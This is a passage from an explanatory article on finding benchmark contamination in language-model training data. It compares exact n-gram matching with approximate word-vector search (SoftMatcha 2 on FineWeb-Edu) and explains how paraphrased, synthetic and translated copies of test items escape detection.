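| 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 20, 20 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 13, 13, 14 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 3 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 | No |
| 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 | No |
| 5 | 6 or 7 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The longest-match score halves at the first insertion, while token coverage stays at 1 through the fourth and drops to zero at the fifth, when every piece is shorter than n tokens. Even spacing is the worst case for the longest match and the n-gram fraction, but with up to four insertions it is the best case for token coverage, because every piece is long enough to match. A single word inserted after the seventh token would leave a seven-token piece that can't match, reducing coverage to 33/40, or 0.83. If all five words in the last row were inserted within the first ten tokens, the last 30 would remain unbroken,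 and token coverage and the longest-match score would both be at least 0.75.

The low scores in the longest-match column matter less if the threshold is also low. With a threshold of 0.12, a typical best value in the 2024 comparison, the longest match would still flag the copy with four insertions, but with a threshold of one half it would miss even the copy with two. A developer who prefers a high threshold because it excludes stock phrases will therefore miss some edited copies.

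A skip budget doesn't help with insertions, because it covers only substitutions. The tool in *Olmo 3* handles them because it doesn't compare the texts position by position, so the item's n-grams match again after the inserted word.

Deleting a word has nearly the same effect as inserting one. The missing word can no longer be matched, so token coverage falls slightly, to 39/40, and the longest-match score again falls to about one half.

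### What approximate search found

*SoftMatcha 2* measured how much exact matching misses in practice. Its search tool uses word vectors (embeddings of single words) to find strings whose words are close, but not necessarily identical, to those in the query. It also allows inserted and deleted words.

For two strings of equal length, the tool calculates the similarity of each pair of words, c₁, c₂ and so on, and combines them as

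similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)),

with β = 10,000. The result is slightly lower than the similarity of the worst-matching pair, so one unrelated word is enough to spoil a match. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have one of 0.85. The formula gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62. Each inserted or deleted word lowers the result further, but common words such as "the" lower it less than informative ones.

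The researchers adapted the exact test that Xu and colleagues had used to find notable contamination in 12 of 24 benchmarks. They searched FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text, for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its 10-token strings had a match in the corpus with a similarity of 0.6 or more.

| Result | Questions |
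|---|---|
| Flagged by exact matching | 338 (13.2%) |
| Flagged only by approximate search | 36 (1.4%) |
| – same content with small changes in wording or punctuation | 18 |
| – same problem with different numbers | 11 |
| – false positives | 7 |

The researchers read all 36 additional matches and judged 29, or 81%, to be real contamination. In one, the corpus contained an MMLU question about direct and alternating current. The researchers say the two versions differed only by a missing "in". The corpus text then gave the answer, that the charges flow "in one direction".

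Some of the other 18 differed from the question only in details such as an added comma. An exact search that removed punctuation first, as GPT-3's did, might have found those, so not all 18 show that approximate matching is needed.

The 11 problems with different numbers are harder to judge. A MATH question gives the sum of two numbers as 25 and their difference as 11 and asks for the larger number. The corpus contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution. A model that learned from this page would know the method but not the answer, 18. The researchers count such cases as leakage. But textbooks contain many problems of this type, and a mathematics benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can learn to solve new ones from old ones. Half of the additional flags were correct if we count only the 18 cases with the same content.

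The approximate search raised the number of flagged questions by about 11%, which is probably a low estimate of what exact matching misses. The tool compares texts word by word and in order, so it can't match a restructured sentence to the original, and its developers acknowledge that it can't match "U.S." with "United States". The requirement that 80% of a question's strings match also excludes partial copies.

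The researchers inspected only the questions that exact matching had missed. They didn't check how many of the other 338 were false positives, or whether the 36 additional questions had raised any model's score. Their results show that approximate search can find more leaked text with a manageable amount of manual checking, but not that it corrects for contamination better.

### Paraphrases and translations

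Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4's contamination check would miss a test problem whose names and numbers had been changed. A thorough paraphrase is even harder to detect, because it may not share even five consecutive words with the original. Token coverage and the longest-match score would then both be zero, so it would not matter which one developers used.

Such paraphrases can now arise by accident, because developers use models to rewrite training text on a large scale. According to *K2-Horizon*, about three quarters of the tokens its developers kept from two large public web datasets were synthetic: rephrased pages, translations into English, and model-written questions and answers based on web documents. If one of the original pages quoted a benchmark question, a rewritten version could keep the question's content but change its wording, and the developers' search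 for benchmark text would then miss it.

Translation hides an item even more completely, since only names, numbers and symbols are likely to survive. The K2-Horizon corpus includes question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from English web pages and the developers then translated into nine other languages. *SoftMatcha 2* would not solve this problem as tested, because it used separate word vectors for each language.

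Searching by meaning could find some of these copies. The developers of the cybersecurity model added a search of this kind after exact string matching. They compared embeddings of benchmark items and training texts and kept pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. They regarded pairs below that range as unrelated and excluded pairs above it as near-duplicates that exact matching had already caught.

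The upper limit can let near-copies escape both stages. If a copy differs from the original in every seventh word, it has no run of eight matching tokens, so the first stage misses it. But the two texts may be so close in meaning that their embedding similarity exceeds 0.95, and the second stage then discards the pair. Removing the upper limit would fix this, and the only drawback would be finding some exact copies twice.
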